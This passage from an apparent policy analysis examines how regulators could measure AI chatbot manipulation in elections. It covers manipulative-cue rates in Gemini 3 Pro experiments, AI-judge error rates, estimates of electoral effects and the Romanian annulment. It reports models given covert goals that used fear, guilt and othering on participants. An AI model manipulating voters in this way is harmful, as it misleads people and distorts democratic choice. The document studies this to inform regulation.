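Propensity is how often an AI system's messages contain listed manipulative techniques. An inspector needs only the transcripts to count these techniques. A persuasion test takes thousands of volunteers, and its results cannot show whether a message persuaded them by fair argument or by manipulation.

### From a list to a count

The inspector first lists the techniques and defines each one precisely enough that two strangers would apply it the same way. Such definitions are hard to write. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define false urgency as pressing someone to decide or act by stressing limited time or creating a sense of scarcity. Their definition doesn't require the deadline to be false, so it covers a text message accurately saying that the polls close in two hours. An election rule would have to require that the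 deadline be false.

Several people then label the same sample of messages independently. Where they disagree, the definition is probably too vague, and the inspector rewrites it. Nobody can read a million conversations, so she uses an AI judge, an LLM that receives the definitions, a few labelled examples and a message, and labels each technique as present or absent. She first compares its labels with human labels on messages she did not use when writing its instructions. If they match well enough, she runs the judge on every message and counts how often each technique appears.

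### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues measured both technique and effect. They ran nine experiments with a total of 10,101 participants, one experiment for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 3,603 people in the policy experiments considered issues such as federal funding for American public broadcasters, tax on British private schools and farm subsidies in India.

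Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, and the researchers then assigned about a third of them at random to each of these conditions:

- Explicit: Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- Non-explicit: the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
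- No AI: participants flipped through cards that mostly argued for one side.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants in the policy experiments rated the policy again and chose whether to sign a petition and whether to donate part of their bonus to a campaigning group that the researchers had invented.

An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight cues. The table's last column gives invented examples of lawful campaigning that could match these cues.

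| Cue | What the judge looks for | Lawful message that could match |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerated or invented dangers | "Crime will soar if she wins" |
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel they have done wrong, including by not acting | "Children pay the price when you stay at home" |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad traits or unfair blame | "The billionaires rigged this economy" |
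| Doubt in one's environment | Undermining trust in other people or institutions | "The newspapers won't tell you this" |
| Doubt in one's perception | Questioning a person's judgement or memory | "You feel better off, but check your bills" |
| False promises | Offering an unlikely reward that one cannot guarantee | A tiny party's pledge to halve rents |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow a group's norms | "Most of your neighbours have already voted" |
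| False urgency or scarcity | Stressing limited time or supply | "Three days left to save our hospital" |

Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when the researchers told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt.

These are shares of responses, and the shares of conversations with at least one cue would be much higher. If cues occurred independently across responses, about 37% of five-response conversations in the non-explicit condition would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 0.37). A rule that caps the rate has to specify whether the cap applies to responses or conversations. It also has to specify whether the rate is measured with real or simulated participants, because the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3% with simulated ones.

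The effects in the policy experiments, calculated from the researchers' counts, were as follows.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least halfway to full agreement, among those neutral or already on that side | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides, among those opposed | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

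Both versions of the chatbot outperformed the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference was not significant. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes.

### Technique as a stand-in for harm

The version instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative responses as the other version, but it was not clearly more persuasive. Among people who started out opposed, the gap between the two versions was about 4 points with a standard error of about 3, so the instruction to manipulate may have added anywhere from nothing to almost 10 points.

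In health, the instruction did make a difference. Participants chose between two invented food supplements. Among those who first preferred the one the model was not promoting, 55% switched when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it had only a covert goal. The researchers did not count manipulative cues in these conversations because they had validated their judge only on policy. The cues may not explain the gap, since participants also found the chatbot less knowledgeable without that instruction.

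In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while othering and doubt in one's environment were associated with more. No cue had a significant association with petitions or donations. These correlations do not establish the effect of any cue on a listener. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. With so many pairs of cues and outcomes, a few will also look significant by chance, and the researchers do not describe correcting for this.

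Other research with real people supports the distinction between technique and effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim such as selling something. The researchers then scored the conversations with existing AI tests for manipulation and deception. The correlation between each score for dishonest or manipulative content and the size of the belief change was within 0.05 of zero. The correlation for an overall rating of persuasiveness was slightly higher, at 0.14.

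Simulated people react differently. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise simulated users in 1,000 scenarios, a fifth of them about civic issues, and scored the models on 15 manipulative techniques. The more a model manipulated, the less its users resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. But GPT-4o both played the users and judged the conversations, so the result may mainly reflect how GPT-4o represents human behavior. Each data point was also an average of 200 conversations, which hides most individual variation.

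A campaign whose chatbot uses twice as many manipulative cues as a rival's has not necessarily changed more votes, and may have changed fewer. Under the EU's AI Act, a cue count could help to prove that a system used a manipulative technique, but not the distortion of behaviour or the harm that the Act also requires. Under a process rule, which bans the techniques themselves, only their use has to be proved, but whoever writes the rule has to defend every technique it bans as wrong in itself.

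The count of manipulative techniques also depends heavily on the deployer's instructions, as the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% shows, so this test too needs to use the campaign's real instructions. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) said Google DeepMind was publishing the materials needed to repeat its human experiments, and warned that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

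When inspecting a developer, the inspector could instead measure how readily its model agrees to manipulate. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to argue for harmful things such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Campaigns rarely ask for anything so extreme, so a good score on this test would tell the inspector little about how a model behaves when a candidate uses it.

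### How far to trust an AI judge

Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge on clear examples labelled by outside experts, and it was right 94.8% of the time. They then tested it on harder examples, which were responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time, and about 30% of its flags were wrong according to those labels.

In a small further exercise, experts labelled some of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.05 with laypeople. The researchers see this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do. It seems at least as much a sign that the definitions cannot be applied reliably to hard cases, which are the ones a campaign would contest in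 court.

A simple percentage of agreement can hide such a failure. In one small check in *The AI's Poker Face*, a human coder found a particular technique in all 19 samples and the AI judge found it in 17. They agreed 89.5% of the time, but a judge that picked 17 samples at random would have done equally well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

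Here observed agreement and chance agreement are both 17/19, so kappa is 0. An inspector will more often have the reverse problem, where few conversations are manipulative. If 1% are, a judge that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its kappa is also 0.

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can perform. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, reports a kappa of 0.52 between an AI judge and an expert on one four-category coding task, and 0.54 between two humans. Even where the two humans agreed, the judge matched them only 45% of the time, but merging the categories into two raised this to 85%. A rule should therefore rely on yes-or-no questions about a message rather than a rating of how manipulative it is.

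*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that LLMs tend to label too much text as propaganda, and that generative models are not yet suitable as reproducible detectors of persuasion techniques. In the paper's own experiment, six small models rated how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. Tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear scored 3.4 out of 5 when the researchers told the models to act as right-leaning users, and 2.4 when they told them to act as left-leaning ones. Endorsing a message is not the same as detecting a technique in it, but the gap is a good reason to check an LLM judge for political slant.

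Average accuracy will not reveal that slant. Suppose two parties each hold 100,000 lawful conversations, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of one party's and 8% of the other's. It is 95% accurate overall, yet one party gets 2,000 false accusations and the other 8,000. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a 95% accurate AI labeller can badly bias results if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. The remedy in *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) is to measure the error rates for each class separately on a carefully labelled sample. For elections, the inspector should also measure them separately for each party.

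Parties will look for such gaps. In 2022, researchers at North Carolina State University studied whether spam filters flagged one party's campaign emails more often than the other's. The Republican National Committee and the party's Senate and House campaign committees then cited the study in a complaint against Google to the Federal Election Commission, which dismissed the complaint. A regulator whose software had such a gap could expect the same complaint, and the consequences would be more serious than misfiled email.

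### One million conversations

When breaches are rare, most flags are false, for single conversations as well as whole campaigns. Suppose campaigns hold 1,000,000 chatbot conversations before an election and 1% of them, or 10,000, are manipulative. Suppose also that the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is roughly how well the Google DeepMind judge did on clear examples.

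The judge flags 9,000 manipulative conversations and 49,500 lawful ones. Only about 15% of its flags are right:

9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 0.15.

For 90% of the flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of lawful conversations, one-fiftieth of its assumed error rate. A flag alone therefore should not trigger an automatic fine or shutdown.

Screening is still worthwhile, because a flagged conversation is 15 times as likely to be manipulative as one picked at random. If the inspector reads 600 randomly chosen flagged conversations at five minutes each, she will find about 90 manipulative ones in 50 hours. She would need to read about 9,000 unscreened conversations to find as many.

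Flags are also more informative when counted across many conversations. In a campaign of 2,000 conversations, the judge will flag about 100 if all are lawful. If 30% are manipulative, it will flag about 610, far more than chance could explain. But a high count could also occur because the campaign is about crime or war, since the judge may wrongly flag any mention of danger as an appeal to fear. The inspector has to compare the campaign with others on similar subjects, then read the conversations before accusing anyone.

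The inspector can correct the overall count for the judge's errors by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-positive rate. In the example, this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%, the true share. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of lawful conversations and the inspector still assumes 5%, she will estimate that 2.2% of conversations are manipulative, more than double the true share.

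### Fear and guilt in ordinary campaigns

The 1% in the example depends on what the list contains, and several of the Google DeepMind cues are common in ordinary campaigning. Emotional appeals outweigh logical ones in nearly three-quarters of political advertisements, according to Brader's *Campaigning for Hearts and Minds*. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) cites a finding that 55% of advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election used a negative strategy. Attack advertisements dominated the airwaves again in the 2026 Senate races, according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Negative Campaign Ads Work*, and such messages often rely on fear or anger.

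Crude detectors flag much of this material. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026) found at least one word from a standard list of fear words in 88.9% of CNN and Fox News segments. In *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025), a trained model rated 46.4% of a collection of Australian political advertisements as highly persuasive. An LLM judge reads context better than a word list, but it still has to decide when fear is excessive, which is also why the "Daisy" advertisement is hard to classify.

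*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) provides the best evidence on how common such tactics are. It analyses more than 300,000 American political emails from the 2020 election cycle. The median active sender used directly deceptive tactics 5% of the time, such as a "from" line that made the email look like part of an existing conversation. The median for sensational clickbait and similar pressure to open the email was 37%.

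If a rule treated that second group as manipulation and chatbots behaved like the emails, 37% of the million conversations would count as manipulative, and 91% of the judge's flags would be correct. But the rule would prohibit more than a third of ordinary campaigning.

The prohibited list should therefore contain only techniques that rely on a falsehood an inspector can check, such as an invented deadline or a fake reply thread. Appeals to fear and guilt can stay in the screening tool, where a flag only prompts a person to read the conversation. A drafter can prohibit repeated messaging and the use of a personal bereavement directly, without making officials decide how guilty a message may make a voter feel. This would cover the strongest case for prohibiting guilt, a chatbot that texts a widower about his late wife every evening, which no leaflet can do.

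### Checking facts instead

An inspector could ignore technique and count false statements. This would catch plain fabrication, for which the Google DeepMind list has no cue. An inspector using that list might miss the false hospital story in case B if the chatbot told it calmly. Yue and colleagues do include fabrication in their list of techniques.

The accuracy of a response predicts its effect on beliefs no better than a count of manipulative cues does. In Shen and colleagues' data, an AI rating of truthfulness had a correlation of 0.004 with the size of the belief change. A rule requiring accuracy would also permit manipulation without lies. In the non-explicit condition, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro not to invent misinformation, but the judge still found manipulative cues in one in eleven responses.

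The inspector should start with a short list of matters that can be checked against a record, such as votes in parliament, the date of the election and who may vote. Predictions and opinions can't be checked this way. An AI checker can search the transcripts for statements about the listed matters and compare each with the record. It will make mistakes, so the base-rate arithmetic applies here too, but a false accusation is much easier to correct because the campaign can point to the record, such as the roll call of a vote. If it were accused of stirring up excessive fear, it could only argue that voters ought to be afraid.

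## Estimating the effect on a whole electorate

A persuasion test measures how much opinions change among people who have agreed to talk. The aggregate effect is the change in opinion or votes across a whole electorate. It is usually much smaller, because most voters never receive a given message, most who receive it ignore it, and many who are persuaded return to their earlier view before polling day. A law that punished only operations that "changed the result" would require someone to estimate this effect and compare it with the winning margin.

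### From a conversation to a vote

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that almost all research on AI persuasion measures only the second step.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

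Voters also have to be willing to engage. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the US and the UK to react to a description of political outreach by a human or a chatbot. People rated the chatbot worse on five measures, including how acceptable it was and how much they trusted the organisation behind it, but they did not report being less willing to take part. A campaign that uses a chatbot may therefore lose goodwill and still have as many conversations. But the encounter was imaginary, and in Wisconsin only about one person in 100 texted back.

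The immediate effect on people who do engage then fades. In the longest follow-up, about a seventh of it remained after five to ten months. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues detected no effect on new donations four and a half months later. A conversation in the last week of a campaign therefore has several times as much effect on the vote as one held months earlier.

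A changed opinion also affects an election only if the person votes. Chatbots may influence turnout more than opinions, since Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that chatbots' effect on petition-signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A chatbot could therefore help a candidate without changing anyone's mind, by getting existing supporters to vote. However, signing a petition online takes much less effort than going to a polling station.

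If opposing campaigns run equally good chatbots and reach the same number of voters, the net effect may be close to zero even though each chatbot persuades voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that in such a contest, power could pass to the companies that build the models, because they decide which positions the models will argue for.

Finally, effects can spread to people whom nobody contacted. In the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed millions of users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2012 that the reminder produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 among users' friends and friends of friends. Much less is known about whether changes of opinion spread as turnout did. An ordinary experiment would miss any such spread, because people in the control group may hear the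 arguments from friends in the treated group.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to account for both of Zaller's steps. They ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total, then tested what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot.

The first experiment was about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition at state colleges. Some participants chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The researchers measured opinion by averaging answers to three questions about immigrants' benefits on a five-point scale. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points immediately and 0.206 after five weeks. The teacher's video had similar effects, at 0.349 and 0.196.

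The chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human. The immediate difference between the groups was 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.033, which rules out a difference of more than about a fifth of the chatbot's effect. This result is consistent with other research on AI labels.

The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with 30–60 second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The two did not differ on a yes/no measure of support, but the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale.

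To estimate costs, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, and one version offered a dollar for taking part. In the first experiment, support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher at the follow-up. With a lasting effect of 5 points, it takes about 20 conversations to persuade one voter. At $2.39 per conversation, that is about $48 per persuaded voter.

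| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter | Voters it might persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000, if 130 million adults saw it |
| Paid volunteers on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500, if every US user took part |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

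The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep 100% of its survey effect in real life, while the advertisement would keep only 1%. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's survey effect would carry over. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects. If both kept 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot between $340 and $530. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and the conversations they collected suggest that Prolific volunteers are easier to engage or persuade than people who arrive through Meta.

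A "persuaded voter" in these figures has changed her mind only about college tuition, and she may still vote for the same candidate.

Two of the assumptions are now out of date. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots clearly outperformed campaign advertisements, which should lower the chatbot's cost. More importantly, the researchers had to pay for every conversation, whereas many voters now start one themselves. The low rate at which people accept an invitation to talk has not obviously changed. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 (0.9%) held a conversation in which they sent at least two messages, the same rate as in Wisconsin.

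### One million contacts

Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 1,000,000 people in a state with 4 million voters. Of these, 5% engage, the conversation raises support for the candidate by 10 percentage points, and 57% of that effect lasts until election day (0.206 / 0.363 ≈ 0.57). The number of changed opinions is

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.57 = 2,850,

or about 0.07% of the voters.

Each input is uncertain, and because they multiply, so do the errors.

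| Change to the example | Changed opinions | Share of 4 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,850 | 0.07% |
| 1% engage, roughly as in Wisconsin | 570 | 0.014% |
| The effect is 4 points | 1,140 | 0.03% |
| 15% of the effect lasts | 750 | 0.02% |
| All three of these at once | 60 | 0.0015% |
| The campaign texts all 4 million voters | 11,400 | 0.29% |

Even the 57% is debatable, because it comes from the five-point scale, while the example counts people who changed sides. On the yes/no question, only about 5 of the original 13 points remained, and using that figure gives about 1,900 changed opinions.

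Changed opinions affect the result only if the people who hold them vote. If 70% of the 2,850 people turn out, the candidate gains 1,995 votes. The margin grows by up to 3,990, because a voter who switches from the opponent changes it by two votes, while one who would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by one. If the opponent runs a similar operation that is half as effective, the gain is halved.

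Such numbers matter only in the few elections that are very close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. Donald Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes in 2016, and Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 in 2020. The operation in the example could have reversed the result in Florida but not in Michigan or Georgia. With the three lower inputs, it would not have reversed any of them.

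### Evidence from real campaigns

Field experiments on ordinary campaigning are a useful check on these estimates because their results reflect reach, inattention and competition. Joshua Kalla, who also worked on both Chen studies, and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), they concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero.

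They found two exceptions, which PoliSciData summarises. Contact long before election day can persuade people when the effect is measured immediately, but the effect tends to fade. Campaigns can also persuade voters when the opponent holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invests heavily in finding out who is persuadable. The canvassing organisation Working America looked for persuadable voters by running experiments early in the campaign, then concentrated on the kinds of voters who had responded. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman (2017), this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

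This exception may matter more for AI than the average does. Working America needed trained canvassers to run its experiments, but a chatbot vendor can randomise every conversation at almost no cost and keep learning who responds to what.

Advertising has small effects too. In 2016 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments in which 34,000 Americans watched campaign advertisements or a control video. On average, the advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an estimate not clearly different from zero. The effects varied little with the message, the sponsor or the viewer, which is evidence against the idea that a campaign can have large effects by choosing the right advertisement for each person.

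*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews two larger field experiments. One delivered an eight-month social media campaign to 2 million persuadable voters and found small differences in turnout between the two candidates' likely supporters. The other removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. It found no effect on turnout, knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

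Given these studies, an ordinary campaign's advertising is unlikely to move millions of votes. But the studies cannot rule out an effect of a tenth of a percentage point on how people vote, which would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida.

The best-studied foreign influence campaign is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter during the 2016 US election. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered one platform and did not randomise exposure, so it is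 weaker evidence than a field experiment. It also did not examine Russia's theft and publication of Democratic emails, which reached voters through the news.

### Whether the fears are overstated

Simon and Altay argue that predictions of AI deciding elections have been wrong so far. AI makes messages cheaper to produce, but production was never the main obstacle to changing votes. Party loyalty, identity and economic circumstances shape most votes, and people form many of these loyalties and identities early in life. A new message also has to compete for attention, as it did in the 2024 US election cycle, which cost more than $15 billion.

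Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, adds that the experiments paid people to talk to chatbots, and that voters will probably discount AI arguments they dislike, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. He is more worried that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news media will erode trust in them. Simon and Altay also warn that alarm about AI could make people less satisfied with democracy. A law that assumes chatbots swing elections would also give losing candidates an excuse, so drafters should take this warning seriously.

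This argument is convincing for texting campaigns, which get response rates near 1% and so play a minor part in a modern election. It is weaker for assistants that people already use every day, because nobody has to pay for reach or persuade the voter to reply. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election. Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had already used one to help decide how to vote (Erikson 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*). One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their parliamentary election in October 2025.

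In a state with 4 million voters, 13% is 520,000 people. If they all used the secretly partisan assistant of case E and it moved their support by only 2 points, 10,400 opinions would change, more than three times as many as in the texting campaign in the worked example. The fading of the effect over time would matter less because people would keep using the assistant. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers generally assume the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media add up, but it treats this as an assumption that needs testing.

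The 2-point figure is invented, because nobody has measured how far a hidden slant moves voters over months of ordinary use. No single assistant has all the users, most political questions to chatbots are only requests for facts, and rival assistants could be slanted in opposite directions. The sceptics' evidence comes from campaigns that had to compete for attention, so it does not settle the question for assistants, although there is no direct evidence of harm yet.

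### Romania's annulled presidential election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had trailed badly in the polls and declared no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, qualified for the runoff by finishing second, about 2,700 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. After a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December.

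Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents. They described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and payments of $381,000 from one TikTok user to others who promoted Georgescu. The court annulled the entire election on 6 December, two days before the runoff, when Romanians abroad were already voting.

Romanian law already allowed the court to annul a presidential election because of fraud that could change who wins or which candidates reach the runoff. The court instead based its annulment on its constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. It cited undeclared campaign funding, unequal opportunities for the candidates, and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI in breach of election law. It did not estimate how many votes any of this had changed.

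Such an estimate would have been very difficult. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third, so the operation would have had to win him roughly that many votes to explain his place in the runoff. At the rate in the worked example, this would take more than 120 million contacts in a country with about 18 million registered voters. TikTok videos work differently from text messages, so the comparison does not show that the court was wrong, but it gives an idea of how much anyone making a claim about the result would have to prove. The contest for second place was much closer. A shift of 2,700 votes could have decided who faced Georgescu, and almost any campaign activity might have caused it.

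In the court's defence, it had two days to decide, and undeclared funding breaches election law however many votes it wins. But the evidence consisted largely of intelligence summaries that Georgescu had no chance to contest in a hearing, and it concerned coordinated accounts and paid influencers more than AI. Later in December, the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up promoting Georgescu. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should annul an election only if irregularities may have affected the outcome, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone.

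Romania held the election again in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won.

### "Changed the result" as an element of the offence

A prosecutor could rarely prove that an operation changed the result of an election. In the worked example, a million texts change between 60 and 2,850 opinions, depending on which defensible assumptions are used, and that range includes Florida's margin of 537 votes. The campaign's records would narrow the estimates of reach and engagement, but not of how much effect each conversation had or how long it lasted.

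An experiment during the campaign would help only a little. The effect in the example averages 0.285 percentage points among the million people contacted, and detecting it would take about 480,000 people in each group, all willing to say how they voted. Turnout is easier to measure because American states record who voted, though not which candidate they chose. Those records let the researchers study 2 million people.

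The element would also produce strange verdicts. If two campaigns ran identical chatbots that told the same lies, only the one in the closer race would be guilty. A candidate certain to win could manipulate voters without risk. Inspectors could never enforce the rule before polling day.

Softening the phrase to "capable of changing the result" solves only the last of these problems. A few hundred leaflets could change the result in a race as close as Florida's, but hardly anything could in a safe seat. The offence should therefore depend on what the operator did and how many people it reached, with no reference to the result.

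The result does matter when a court decides whether to order a new election. The court then needs a range of estimates of the effect. If even the highest plausible estimate is well below the margin, the winner should keep the seat, whatever penalty the operator faces. If the lowest plausible estimate exceeds the margin, the case for a new vote is strong. Most disputes over close elections will fall between the two, so the law should specify in advance who bears the burden of proof, and judges won't have to decide it in the two days before a runoff.

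## Measuring scale and detecting hidden coordination

If an offence depends on how many people an operation reached, the inspector needs a unit for measuring reach and a way to tell which accounts belong to the operation. France's 2018 law applies only to "massive" spread but doesn't specify a unit.

The measured scale of a campaign can depend heavily on whether messages or views are counted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, who asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. Six X accounts posted one each. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views and the least popular got 57, probably because the first came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the second from one with 827. Counting messages would give those two tweets equal weight.

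### Seven units and how to get round them

| Unit | Who holds the data | How to fake the count | How to split the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Platforms, phone companies, texting firms | Delete posts before an inspection | Keep each account under the limit and add accounts |
| Conversations | The deployer or its vendor | Log a chat that lasts for weeks as one conversation | Hire several vendors |
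| People reached | Platforms | Buy artificial views | Use many platforms, none of which sees the total |
| Accounts under one controller | Platforms, which see logins and devices | Give each account its own device and internet address | Let subcontractors run small groups |
| Share of output that is automated | The deployer | Have a person click "approve" on each AI draft | Mix in human-written filler |
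| Spending | Banks, vendors, election authorities | Book the work as commercial marketing | Pay through several companies |
| Computing use | Developers and cloud providers | Hide political prompts among other work | Use several developers' models, or a private machine |

The number of people reached is the measure closest to what the rule is meant to limit, but operators can inflate it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform, linked to a technology company in Istanbul, that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. Its users could choose how many artificial views a post or account got, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, a figure Anthropic could not verify. If the rule limited reach, a campaign could buy fake views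 for its opponent to push the opponent over the limit.

Even real views may be weak evidence of influence. OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 YouTube views for an operation that used an AI newsreader, but saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos or cited them in the media.

Computing use is a poor measure of scale because generating text requires so little of it. A laptop that generates 20 words a second can produce 100,000 posts of 50 words each in under three days.

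The automated share of an operation is no better as a measure, since people can do most of the work in a covert operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that the company named "Dark Clark". The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also appear to have controlled a research centre whose local employees wrote much of its published material. Those employees seem to have had no idea they were working for Russians, Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). A rule that applied only to mostly automated operations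 would exempt this one.

Almost every limit fails if it applies to a single account, vendor or month, because the operator can spread the activity over more of them. In an operation that defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, each fake account had instructions to post 20 times a day. A daily limit of 50 posts per account would not have caught the operation, however many accounts it used.

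A limit should apply to the controller, meaning whoever directs or pays for the activity, and should count their activity across all accounts, vendors and platforms. US securities law similarly requires investors who agree to act together to combine their shares when checking whether they have passed the 5% threshold for disclosure.

### Messages against accounts

Suppose a rule sets two limits for each controller: 10,000 messages a month, and ten accounts that hide who runs them.

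In a town council race, a consultant runs 300 accounts that pose as local residents. Each posts twice a week for four weeks, which makes 2,400 messages. This total is under the message limit, so that limit would miss the campaign even if the inspector found every account. The account limit would catch it, because the consultant has 30 times as many hidden accounts as the rule allows. As with the fake citizens of case C, the accounts deceive by making many people seem to agree, and 2,400 posts are enough to do that. Lowering the message limit to 2,000 would catch the consultant, but it would also catch a candidate who sends one honest text to each of 2,500 supporters.

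Suppose a lobby group runs a single chatbot account on a messaging app. The chatbot poses as a nurse and writes to 200,000 voters. The group is well within the account limit but has sent 20 times the permitted number of messages.

The two limits should have different consequences. An honest campaign has no obvious need for more than ten hidden accounts, so the rule can prohibit them without affecting a party that has 200 openly named branch accounts. But an honest campaign may well send more than 10,000 messages, so passing that limit should only require it to keep its records for the inspector.

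### How investigators link accounts

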